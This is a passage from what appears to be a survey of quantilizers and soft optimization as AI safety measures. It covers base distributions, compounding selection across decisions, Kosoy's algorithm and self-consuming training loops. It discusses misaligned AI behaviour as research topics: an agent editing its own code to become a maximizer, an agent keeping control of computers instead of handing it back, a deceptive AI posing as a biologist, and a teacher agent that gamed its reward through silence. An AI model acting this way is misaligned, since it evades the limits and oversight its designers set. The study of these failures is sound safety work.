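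A narrow task suits a quantilizer better, but it must still meet several conditions. Doing moderately better than a person must be enough. Everything the designers care about must appear in either the score or the demonstrations, and the agent must not displace rare, valuable actions that the score does not capture. The score must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to justify the added risk; otherwise imitation is at least as good. Carey's theorems concern guarantees, and his experiments, described in a later section, did not match them neatly.

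### When no value of q works

Even if hidden effects are only ever harmful, a quantilizer is useful only if D contains actions worth selecting. In the favourable case, most of D's probability lies on harmless actions with mediocre proxy scores. A smaller share lies on harmless actions that score better, and a much smaller share lies on actions that score best but have large hidden costs. A suitable q takes in most of the better-scoring harmless actions, so the harmful ones make up only a small part of what the agent samples from.

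If q is too large, it includes too many mediocre actions, and if it is too small, mostly harmful ones remain, as with the 1,000 plans. But if every high-scoring action is also very harmful, no q will help, and the designers' real mistake was their choice of proxy. The cleaning robot that is rewarded for each litre of bleach it uses comes close to this case. Once it has used as much as the floor needs, it can score higher only by wasting bleach.

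An alternative is to set the cut-off by score instead of probability, for example by sampling from all actions that score within 10 per cent of the best. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. In the running example, no other action scores within 10 per cent of E, so the agent always chooses E, as a maximizer would. The design also has no fixed cost multiplier. If the agent samples the qualifying actions in proportion to D, the multiplier is 1 divided by their total probability under D. That probability may be tiny, which would make the multiplier very large.

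Designers can improve the odds by ensuring that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. If they want one paper clip, they can cap the score at one paper clip and give the agent access to simple equipment for melting steel and drawing it into wire, along with a pair of mechanical arms. At least one harmless plan then achieves the maximum score, and many similar plans probably do too. Because the designers set the cap, they also know what score counts as close to the best. The approach relies on people judging correctly that a safe plan exists, which is easy for a paper clip and much harder for a cure for cancer.

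Capping the score can also help an ordinary quantilizer. If the designers cap U at 3 in the running example, actions C, D and E tie for first place. A 0.1-quantilizer that divides its probability among tied actions in proportion to the distribution D then chooses E one time in thirty instead of one time in ten, and its expected hidden cost falls from 10 to 3.3. However, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer action D to action C.

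### Would it help to cut off the very top?

Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asked why an agent shouldn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the action at the 99th percentile. Skipping the best-scoring actions removed all the exploits among the 1,000 plans, but only because every exploit scored above the sampled band.

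In the running example, cutting off the top works very well if E is the harmful action. An agent that skips the best 1 per cent of the distribution D and samples from the next 10 per cent takes action D nine times in ten and C otherwise. Its net value is 4.8, compared with −3.5 for the 0.1-quantilizer. But if the distribution's expected hidden cost of 1 came entirely from action D, both agents would have an expected cost of 10. The ordinary quantilizer would again have a net value of −3.5, while the agent that skips the top would have −5.2, because it gives up the best-scoring action without lowering its expected cost.

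Cutting off the top therefore makes sense only if the designers know something about where the harm lies. Gillen shows that the best strategy depends on the form of that knowledge. If the designers know only a limit on the average gap between proxy and true utility under D, the best strategy is always an ordinary quantilizer. Gillen instead bounds how much probability the predictor gives to the true utilities, and the best strategy under that bound sometimes leaves out the top of the distribution.

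It also matters how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on what happens when an agent selects ever more strongly on a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the error, a very high score usually reflects a high true value, and further selection remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, the link between score and goal weakens and eventually disappears among the top scorers. In the worst case the link turns negative, so more selection lowers the expected true value, and only then is there a clear reason to avoid the top scorers.

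A group at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, worked through examples of this kind in *AISC team report: Soft optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023). In one, true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the typical size of the error varies between actions. Extremely high scores then come mostly from actions with large errors. Expected true value is greatest at a modest score and falls back towards the average for all actions at extreme scores. In this example, the top-scoring actions are no better on average than a random pick, but they are not disastrous either.

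Another of the group's examples combines several sources of error with different averages. Expected true value then rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases, which the group calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster". Excluding the highest scores would not remove the dips at lower scores, and an agent aiming for the 99th percentile might end up in one.

If designers knew the distribution of errors exactly, they could work out the expected true value of each action given its score and have the agent take the best one, with no need for a cut-off or randomness. The AISC group accepts that maximising expected utility is always right for an agent with correct beliefs about the true utility. Quantilizing is a response to beliefs that nobody can fully trust. An agent that maximises expected value under a slightly wrong estimate of the errors is again maximising a proxy, and it will favour the actions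 whose errors the estimate misses. Adding an estimate of how wrong the first one is doesn't solve the problem, because the second estimate can also be wrong.

Replies to Altair's question follow the same division. One reply accepts a cut-off at the top for a simple job such as stacking blocks, as long as most of the danger comes from freak actions with extreme scores. But curing cancer lies far outside what people ordinarily do. An agent restricted to plans at the 99th percentile of human behaviour would avoid the freak actions but never find the cure.

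## Where the human-like base distribution comes from

When a quantilizer behaves like a person, it is only because its base distribution D is human-like. Nothing in the quantilizer's rule is specific to people, and the 1/q bound holds even if D consists of random motor commands.

MIRI gives the example of an agent meant to cure cancer that could instead lower cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. An imperfect goal may give this plan a high score. A quantilizer avoids it only because people who work on cancer would almost never do this. If designers build the base distribution D in some other way, the plan could be as likely as developing a new drug.

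### A base distribution without people

The simplest base distribution gives every option the same probability. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer with this distribution still tends to keep its options open, much as a maximizer does.

The proof compares how many utility assignments favour survival with how many favour death. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, going left leads to death, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, so a maximizer stays alive in the other four. A 0.5-quantilizer with a uniform D takes the best outcome with probability 2/3 and the second-best with probability 1/3, so it is more likely to die than to survive only in the same two cases. In general,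 if staying alive leads to n times as many comparable outcomes as dying, at least n times as many assignments favour survival as favour death.

Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking because an agent that is still running can reach more outcomes than one that has stopped. Their result covers every way of shuffling the utilities, including goals that nobody would write, so it does not predict what an agent with a particular goal will do. The result also depends on D being uniform.

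Suppose an agent has finished a job and can either hand back control of a company's computers or keep control and use it in one of two ways. People in that position hand back control 90 per cent of the time and choose each of the other options 5 per cent of the time. A 0.5-quantilizer based on them hands back control at least 80 per cent of the time, whatever the utilities of the three options. But at q = 0.05 the agent always takes the option with the highest utility, so it keeps control in four of the six possible rankings of the options. A human D therefore counteracts the tendency to seek power only if the people it imitates seek power rarely compared with q.

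This protection makes a quantilizer somewhat less flexible. Turner and Tadepalli's example of an agent without the tendency is a "stubborn" one that makes the same choice whatever its goal, and a human D makes a quantilizer more like that agent. They speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can redirect them towards many different outcomes.

### How the description of actions changes D

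A uniform D also depends on how the designer describes the options. With five actions, each has a probability of 20 per cent. If the designer replaces action E with a thousand slight variants of it, their combined probability is 99.6 per cent.

Continuous actions cause the same problem. Suppose a van can make a 100-kilometre journey at any speed from 10 to 100 kilometres an hour. The van exceeds 50 kilometres an hour on about 56 per cent of journeys if D is uniform over speeds, but on only about 11 per cent if D is uniform over journey times.

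Records of real journeys avoid this, because the share of drivers who exceed a given speed is the same in either unit. But a designer with few records must decide which unrecorded actions resemble the recorded ones, and that decision again depends on the units.

The designer also decides how much counts as one action, from a single movement or keystroke to a complete plan. A harmful plan that people rarely follow has a low probability when the whole plan is one action, but each of its steps may be something people do every day.

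### Recordings of people at work

The most direct way to get D is to record people doing the job. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that demonstrations capture behaviour hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup. An agent that samples only from the recordings can't choose an action that nobody in them took.

But the people in the recordings may behave unsafely. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) mentions drivers who sometimes break the speed limit or drift out of their lane. Selecting by U can make such lapses more common. If 5 per cent of recorded trips involve dangerous speeding and U rewards early arrival, those trips rank highest, and a 0.1-quantilizer speeds on half its journeys. The paper adds that behaviour that is safe for a human may be unsafe for a robot with a different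 body.

Designers can try to correct for human mistakes in the recordings. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats each recorded action as one of several nearby actions the person might have intended, then looks for a simple policy that fits. Allowing for larger mistakes gives a simpler policy, but it may depart further from what people actually did. If it does, the evidence that people have behaved this way without disaster no longer fully applies to it.

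Recordings cover only situations that have already occurred. For other situations, the designer needs a model that predicts what a person would do. If the model is so accurate that it predicts a single action with near certainty, the quantilizer has nothing to select from. One remedy is to vary irrelevant details, for example by asking what the person would do if the options came in a different order or the room were slightly colder. The predictions then vary according to which plans happen to occur to people. This remedy works badly if the detail matters, as temperature does for someone deciding whether to wear a jacket.

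### Behavioural cloning

The standard way to build such a model is **behavioural cloning**, which trains a policy on pairs of situations and human actions to raise the probability it gives to the recorded actions. This training strongly penalises the policy for giving almost no probability to something people did, but hardly penalises it for giving a small probability to something they never did.

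*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that a clone gets closer to the expert as the number of demonstrations grows. It measures closeness by the **Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** from the expert to the clone, which is the average of log(expert's probability ÷ clone's probability) over the actions the expert takes, leaving out those the expert never takes.

For example, suppose expert administrators never wipe a server, but the clone does so one time in a thousand. The divergence between them is only about 0.001 nats when averaged over the experts' actions, but infinite when averaged over the clone's. If U ranks wiping the server first, a 0.001-quantilizer based on the clone will do it every time. The bound on expected harm still holds, but it is a multiple of the clone's expected harm rather than the experts', which is zero.

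Errors are also most likely in situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Physical AI* explains that a small mistake, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead a robot into a situation that no demonstrator encountered. A quantilizer may reach such a situation sooner than an ordinary clone because it favours high-scoring actions, which may be unusual.

One remedy in the survey is to have an expert show the robot what to do in the situations its own policy leads to. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) combines a training method that counters the effects of the policy's own errors with a controller that handles uncertainty about the environment, and demonstrates this on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions. Such a constraint works when someone can mark the unsafe regions in advance, but it doesn't cover hidden costs, which are by definition harms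 that nobody specified.

### Prompting a generative model

Text written by people covers far more situations than recordings of a single job. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore suggests training a generative model on human text and prompting it to continue a good person's description of how they will accomplish a task. Each continuation is one sample from the base distribution D.

The model might imitate someone who merely believes they are good. Prompting it to imitate someone good and *extremely capable* produces better plans but also increases the risk. For instance, the model might imitate a biologist whose beneficial technology happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. The prompt would then make the base distribution D more dangerous before the quantilizer selects anything.

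Selecting high-scoring samples adds to the danger, because when q is small they may not resemble anything a human would write. The agent may choose a plan in which the model imitates a biologist more capable than any who is likely to be alive, a real biologist having the best idea of their life, or a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. Suppose one continuation in 100,000 is of this last kind and these score highest. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose one of them once in 10,000 decisions, and a 0.0001-quantilizer once in ten.

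A commenter on Jermyn's post replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents not built on generative models, not to make generative models safer. The commenter thought unsafe training data was a bigger problem than the trade-off between selection and safety. Another commenter suggested repeatedly training the model on its own outputs, so that what it produces for a "pretty good" biologist gradually improves. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for a superhuman biologist straight away, but found it plausible that a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

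The choice of model also matters. A chatbot trained with rewards no longer simply predicts what people write, as the goblins in ChatGPT's answers showed. A model trained only to predict text is closer to a human D, though it also imitates any unsafe behaviour in that text. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, an advocate of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

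### Delegating to a maximizer

Taylor responds to the worry about delegation by arguing that people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer. This argument works only if delegation is rare in the situation the agent faces and q is not similarly small.

How often people hand a task to a powerful optimiser can vary greatly between situations. Across all office work, it might be once in a million tasks. Among programmers with a hard problem, a deadline and an AI agent already open, it might be one in five, and a 0.1-quantilizer could then delegate every time. Few people had this option when Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015, but records of human work now include people who routinely use AI agents. The danger depends on what the quantilizer delegates to, and a good record of delegating to weak systems is little evidence that delegating to a much stronger one is safe.

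Delegating to a maximizer is also likely to score well, since a maximizer is good at raising U. Delegation would therefore tend to rank near the top, where the quantilizer multiplies an action's probability by 1/q.

A quantilizer might be able to turn itself into a maximizer by editing its own code to set q to nearly zero. No human has ever had a q to change, so there are no demonstrations of people declining to do so, and the model has to extrapolate from choices that are only loosely similar. Taylor's reply therefore needs a D that gives very low probability to actions no person has ever been able to take.

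### Why careful imitators fail in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that imitation is unreliable in exactly these cases, even for an ideal learner. They study an agent that maximises U while keeping its total KL divergence from an imitator within a budget, and they name quantilization as a closely related approach. Their imitator is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs every hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and updates the weights as evidence arrives. Their main theorem rests on the following argument:

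1. Each hypothesis is a computer program that predicts human actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it.
2. Any program that imitates people well has a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first snowfall in the agent's history. From then on it predicts behaviour that nearly maximises U.
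3. The twin needs extra code to recognise the event, calculate U and search for a policy that reaches a target value. If this takes Δ bits, the twin starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
4. Before the event, both programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them.
5. After the event, the imitator still gives a share of roughly 2^−Δ to near-maximal behaviour. The agent can adopt that behaviour for a total divergence of about Δ bits, however long it continues.

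This bound does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have then already happened, so the next new event takes more code to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of that code grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

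The argument also applies to a quantilizer that samples whole policies from such an imitator. Any behaviour is at most about 2^Δ times as likely under the twin as under the imitator, so the twin stays within the cap for q = 2^−Δ. No strategy within that cap has a higher expected U than the quantilizer, so the quantilizer scores at least as well as the twin. If only harmful policies can score that well, the quantilizer is harmful too.

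The larger Δ is, the less this matters. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the extra code small, but a program that searches over policies could easily need hundreds of bits. In that case, the twins would add almost nothing to the risk of a 0.01-quantilizer that makes one choice, because it applies only 6.6 bits of selection. The argument is more worrying for a very small q or for an agent whose selection adds up over many decisions.

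### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a real language model has a similar weakness. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the agent's base policy. The agent earned more reward when another model rated the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral was capped at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

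With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget to establish this pattern, but continuing it used little more because Mixtral then predicted further silence. With 10 nats, the agent moved towards the same behaviour with moderate success. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time.

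A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the base model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly stay silent even that often when students say things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed close to the base model but moved further from the people whose text trained it. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often.

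The experiment supports only part of the theory. The theorem requires the dangerous policy to be simple because it maximises reward, but silence is simple for other reasons. The selection pressure was also far stronger than in a mild quantilizer. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000, whereas a single choice by a 0.1-quantilizer uses at most 2.3 nats.

### Imitators that ask for help

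Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that errs on the side of caution by giving each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses about the demonstrators assigns. Suppose three hypotheses assign wiping a server probabilities of 0.02, 0.001 and 0, and answering an email 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. The imitator then wipes the server with probability 0 and answers the email with probability 0.5. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

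With a cautious enough setting, the true description of the demonstrators is very likely to stay in the set. As long as it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do. A quantilizer that multiplies the imitator's probabilities by at most 1/q therefore gives no action more than 1/q times its human probability, so the original cost bound holds relative to the humans' actual behaviour. If the probabilities of the available actions add up to less than q, the agent uses the remaining probability to ask for help.

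The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which bounds the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator, the direction that ordinary cloning leaves uncontrolled. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero over time. Cohen and colleagues could not test the imitator because nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. Several neural networks might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis.

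In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a policy known to be safe to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The user sets the acceptable level of risk, and the method guarantees, with a finite amount of data, that the new policy stays within it. They tested the method on tasks that included question answering and biomolecular engineering. However, it needs a measure of the harm to be controlled, which designers lack when the harm is hidden.

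Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose an agent that does not use an imitator. It maximises expected reward but allows for the possibility of a loss far larger than any it has experienced. After a long run of high rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose from trying something new. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a threshold.

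They prove that the agent, when acting on its own, never triggers an event with a sufficiently simple description unless a mentor has triggered it before. But the theorem doesn't limit how often the agent repeats something a mentor has done once, whereas a quantilizer with an accurate human D would keep a rare action rare each time it chose.

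## What happens when decisions repeat

The 1/q cap applies to a single choice, but most jobs require many choices, and the increases in probability can multiply across them. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### How the multiplier compounds

Suppose that in the running example the agent can reach D and E only through an administrator's console. It first chooses A, B, C or the console, which people open 10 per cent of the time. Once there, people choose D nine times in ten and E once in ten. People therefore reach all five outcomes as often as before, and E still does 100 points of hidden harm.

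| Agent | Chance of E | Multiplier on E | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 1% | 1 | 1.25 |
| q = 0.5, applied once to the outcomes | 2% | 2 | 1.3 |
| q = 0.5, applied at each step | 4% | 4 | −0.4 |
| q = 0.1, applied once to the outcomes | 10% | 10 | −3.5 |
| q = 0.1, applied at each step | 100% | 100 | −80 |

A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses step by step always opens the console, because that action makes up the best tenth of what people do first. It then always picks E, because E makes up the best tenth of what people do next. It reaches the same outcome as a maximizer even though it stays within its cap at both steps.

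The same thing happens over longer episodes. The probability of a sequence of events is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment responds in the same way to the agent as to a person, so its probabilities cancel when we divide the agent's probability of producing the sequence by the person's. This leaves one ratio of action probabilities for each step, none larger than 1/q, so over T steps the multiplier can reach (1/q)^T.

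For ten steps at q = 0.1, that factor is ten billion. If one person in ten would take each step of a harmful plan, independently of the other steps, people would complete the plan once in ten billion episodes, while the quantilizer might complete it every time.

A designer who wants a total multiplier of 10 over ten steps needs a q of about 0.79 at each step, since 0.79 to the tenth power is about a tenth. The agent then discards only the worst 21 per cent of human behaviour each time. Over 100 steps, q has to be about 0.977, and over 1,000 steps about 0.998, at which point the agent is barely distinguishable from one that imitates humans.

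### Harms that add up and harms that don't

Repeating a decision does not always weaken the guarantee. Suppose a human trader has a one-in-ten chance of selling a certain share each day, whatever they did before, and a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks selling first sells it every day. If each sale costs other people £1,000, the human trader causes an average of £1,000 of harm over ten days and the agent causes £10,000. The ratio is 10, the same as for a single day.

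This holds for any number of days, because the expected total harm is the sum of the expected harms on each day. Each day's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human figure, so the expected total is at most 1/q times the human total.

Now suppose a single sale does no harm, but ten in a row cause a crash that costs £1 billion. Human traders sell ten times in a row in only one of every ten billion ten-day periods, so their expected harm is 10 pence per period, while the agent does it in every period and causes £1 billion of harm each time.

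A stranger example shows how misleading it can be to assume that harm adds up across decisions. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and D gives each choice a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the agent's trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI, the agent has only doubled the probability of each trade. A designer who adds up the harm from each trade would conclude that the agent does at most twice the harm of random trading. But random trading would produce that record with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000.

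A quantilizer that picked each trade separately for profit would have no reason to write this program. But relying on the additive assumption as a guarantee is dangerous, because it doesn't rule out an agent that would write it. It would be useful to have an assumption weak enough to be believable but strong enough to permit ordinary step-by-step quantilizing. Early work on quantilizers left this as an open question.

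Additive costs alone are also not enough to keep the multiplier at 1/q. In the console example, all the harm comes from one outcome, yet the multiplier still reaches 100. The rounds must be independent too, so that an early choice can't take the agent somewhere people seldom go.

### Quantilizing the whole policy

The original cost bound holds again if the agent makes only one quantilized choice. It ranks complete policies by their expected return, instead of ranking actions at each step, then samples one from the best fraction q of the policies a person might follow and carries it out. The proof doesn't assume that an action is short, so the bound also applies to a policy that lasts a year. It covers every non-negative hidden cost, including crashes that only ten sales in a row would cause.

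Suppose an agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and scores that number. D is uniform, and q is one eighth. If the agent quantilizes each round separately, both numbers lie between 0.875 and 1. Random choice would produce such a pair one time in 64, so the multiplier is 64. If the agent quantilizes the pair, it samples from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, and the multiplier is 8. Its average total falls from about 1.88 to 1.67, because the sample now includes pairs in which a high number offsets a mediocre one.

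Over long episodes the loss is much larger. The next table assumes 100 independent rounds of the original five-action example.

| Agent | Average U per round | Largest multiplier on a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 2.25 | 1 |
| Each round separately, q = 0.977 | 2.28 | 10 |
| Whole sequence at once, q = 0.1 | about 2.7 | 10 |
| Each round separately, q = 0.1 | 6.5 | 10^100 |

For the same total multiplier, quantilizing the whole sequence is better than spreading the selection evenly over the rounds. But luck tends to even out over 100 rounds, so the best tenth of human sequences are not much better than average. If the designers have good reason to believe that the harms are additive and the rounds are independent, they give up most of the possible benefit by insisting on the stricter bound for the whole sequence.

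Quantilizing policies is also hard to compute. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 5^100 policies that pick a fixed action in every state, or about 8 × 10^69. A maximizer faces the same number but can work backwards, because the best action now depends only on how good the next states are. The rule "take a policy from the top tenth" doesn't break up like this. Whether a policy makes the cut depends on how its total return compares with those of all the others. (Agents that pass a target return from step to step avoid the problem in another way.)

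If q is large, the agent can sample a batch of policies and choose the best one, as it would with single actions. But it needs a simulator to compare them, since it can't repeat the same week in the real world to try each policy.

Another shortcut is to protect only against harms that a machine-learning model can represent. One network is trained to find a cost function that rates the agent as badly as possible compared with D, while the agent is trained to score well without incurring that cost. Designers could test this with existing methods. However, the guarantee no longer covers harms the network fails to find, which may be ones the designers also missed.

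### Kosoy's algorithm

In *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy showed that the calculation becomes manageable if hidden costs have a suitable structure. The paper uses a finite Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

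In this model, each state has a reward and a hidden cost, and both add up over time, with later steps counting for less. The designers know the reward in each state but not the hidden cost. All they know about the hidden costs is that none is negative and that a reference policy, which takes the place of D, has an average hidden cost of at most k.

The method compares how much time two policies spend in each state. A state's **visit share** is the proportion of time a policy spends there, weighted by the discount factor γ:

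visit share of s = (1 − γ) × Σ γⁿ × (probability of being in s at step n)

The shares of all the states add up to 1. Let M be the largest ratio, over all states, between the agent's visit share and D's. As with single actions, the agent's average hidden cost is at most kM, so its guaranteed value is

average reward − k × M

Kosoy calls a policy **quantilal** if it makes this guarantee as high as possible. The designer doesn't set q. A larger k penalises each departure from D more heavily, so the policy stays closer to human behaviour.

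To find such a policy, the algorithm doesn't search through policies at all. It looks for numbers x(s, a), each giving the share of time that the agent spends in state s and takes action a there. It makes the guaranteed value V as large as possible under these conditions:

- No x(s, a) is negative, and together they add up to 1.
- The time spent in each state matches the flow into it. For every state s, the sum of x(s, a) over all actions equals (1 − γ) times the probability of starting in s, plus γ times the total flow from other states and from s itself.
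- x(s, a) is zero in any state that D never visits.
- For every state s that D does visit, V is at most the average reward minus k times the agent's share of s divided by D's share of s.

The flow condition rules out impossible plans, such as spending all day in a state that the agent can reach only half the time. Because all the conditions are linear, this is a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Under the resulting policy, the agent in state s takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b.

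With 100 states and five actions, the linear program has 501 unknowns, while a direct search would have to compare 5^100 policies. Kosoy had already shown how to get arbitrarily close to a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The linear program finds an exact one, also in polynomial time.

In the console example, suppose the final outcomes last so long that the steps leading to them hardly count. With k = 1, the algorithm reproduces the 0.6-quantilizer, which had the best guarantee when there was only one decision. The agent opens the console one time in six instead of one in ten. It then chooses between D and E in the same proportions as a person would, so it reaches E one time in sixty. The agent departs from human proportions only at the first step, whereas a step-by-step quantilizer would select again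 between D and E.

The environment limits which visit shares are possible, so the result is generally not a top fraction of anything. Like an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal policy can choose each action from the current state alone, but it may have to choose at random, which a maximizer never needs to do.

The assumptions are demanding because the agent must know the transition probabilities and D's visit share in every state. Rare states matter most here and are the hardest to measure. If people enter a dangerous state once in 100,000 steps but the designers estimate once in 10,000, the agent may enter it ten times as often as the designers intended.

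The model can represent a harm that depends on a sequence of actions only if the state records the relevant past. For the ten sales in a row, a counter from 0 to 10 is enough. For the million trades, the model would need a separate state for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible records. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would be impractical at that size. Even chess has more than 10^40 positions, so a practical version would have to group similar states, and it might put a harmful state in with harmless ones.

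### Judging each stretch separately

A step-by-step quantilizer is most dangerous when it ranks each small action by how well it serves a distant goal. One proposal is to divide the task into short stretches and rank the agent's options for each stretch by how good the user would judge the situation to be at the end of that stretch.

In chess, for example, the agent would look a few moves ahead for a position the user considers strong but would need some luck to reach. An agent that does this throughout the game should play much better than the user, though worse than an engine that simply tries to win. The multiplier still compounds over the whole game, but the agent is no longer steering each move towards an end the user can't see.

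The objection is that people misjudge positions. Chess engines are so much better than people that many of the moves both rate highly may be good for reasons people have misunderstood. This leads to pleasant surprises in chess, but elsewhere an agent that repeatedly selects for the user's approval may accumulate situations that the user wrongly approves of. In that case, the proposal relies heavily on the user's judgement.

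### Selecting again from the selected

So far D has stayed fixed across the agent's choices. Selection also compounds when a designer keeps retraining D on its own best outputs, as the cross-entropy method does on purpose. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2003) explains the method with a game in which a program must guess ten hidden bits and is told after each guess only how many were right.

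The program starts by treating each bit as a coin toss. It makes 50 guesses, keeps the best tenth, and sets the probability of a 1 in each position to the share of those kept guesses with a 1 there. Then it repeats this with the new probabilities. In the example, the score a guess needed to be kept rose from 7 to 9 and then to 10. After three rounds, the program guessed the hidden bits with certainty.

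Random guessing would find the answer one time in 1,024. After a single round, the fitted probabilities give it a chance of about one in 27, roughly 38 times higher. A 0.1-quantilizer could have raised the chance by a factor of at most 10. The extra increase comes from refitting, because the program models each bit separately and can combine good parts of different guesses into an answer that was not among the guesses it kept. A neural network that trains on its best outputs may also generalise beyond them, and the limit of 1/q per round is then no longer reliable.

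The tutorial also includes a version that keeps the original distribution as its reference. It estimates the probability of rare events, such as an unusually long shortest path through a network. In each round, it weights every sample by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the current one, which cancels the effect of earlier rounds. The ideal distribution for this task is the original one restricted to outcomes above a threshold, which is the distribution a quantilizer samples from.

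In the network example, the event has a probability of about 1 in 75,000, and the weighted method estimated it about 2,000 times faster than plain sampling of similar accuracy. The method might therefore help a quantilizer with a very small q find good candidates, although a fitted distribution only approximates the exact one and could exceed its cap. For optimisation, de Boer and colleagues drop the weights because the starting distribution is arbitrary. That reason doesn't apply to a quantilizer, whose safety comes entirely from its starting distribution.

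Reinforcement learning researchers have used the unweighted version to find the best action. In *Actor-Expert*, Lim, Joseph and colleagues (2018) train one component to estimate Q-values and another to choose actions. The second component is updated with the cross-entropy method separately for each state, and it gradually concentrates its probability on the actions with the highest Q-values. On four standard tasks with continuous actions, the method did as well as its competitors or better. This concentration helps find the best action, but it would turn a quantilizer into a maximizer. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* offers a variant that optimises the average score instead of a quantile, but this only makes the search for a maximum more accurate, so the drift doesn't come from noisy scoring.

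Generative models can go through a similar process without anyone planning it. People who use an image generator often pick the best of several pictures and post it online, where it may become training data for the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) finds, through mathematical analysis, that this loop implicitly optimises for users' preferences. Some developers build such a loop deliberately. *Iterative RandOpt* describes a method that randomly changes a language model's weights, keeps the versions that do best on a task, combines them into one model and repeats the process. Its developers report 92.9 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

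Mixing some of the original distribution back in at every round can slow the drift. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that this has a regularising effect, meaning that it limits how far training moves the model. The effect depends heavily on the proportion mixed in. Suppose each round keeps the top tenth, and a harmful action that starts at 1 per cent always ranks first. If half of each new distribution comes from the original, the action's share still climbs to about 50 per cent within three rounds. If 95 per cent comes from the original, it settles at 1.9 per cent. In this simple model, where q is the fraction kept, the original has to make up more than 1 − q of the mixture, here 90 per cent, to stop the increases from compounding.

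The risk is different if the model also helps decide what counts as good. *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers a system in which each round of quantilizing selects question-answering programs, which then propose both the base distribution and the scoring rule for the next round. The bound on the risk of catastrophe is useful for one round, but it weakens with each further round until it is no longer useful. A poor scoring rule chosen by chance can also select a poor program, which then proposes a worse rule, and the procedure won't necessarily correct the error.

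The proposal would work better if each round made the next one safer. With a constant risk of 1 in 1,000 per round, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 rounds is about 63 per cent. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 and halved every round, the total would stay below 1 in 500 however many rounds there were. The system could start with small changes to a program people already trust, and stop when it could no longer find a clear improvement. But the programs from earlier rounds would have to check whether the risk had really halved, and an error in that check could let through a change that causes a catastrophe.

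## Best-of-n sampling and penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models face much the same problem as the designer of a quantilizer. They usually optimise a score from a **reward model**, a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. This score is the proxy utility U. The base distribution D is replaced by a **reference policy**, the language model as it was before this round of optimisation, which supplies the trusted behaviour. Each complete answer to a prompt is one action.

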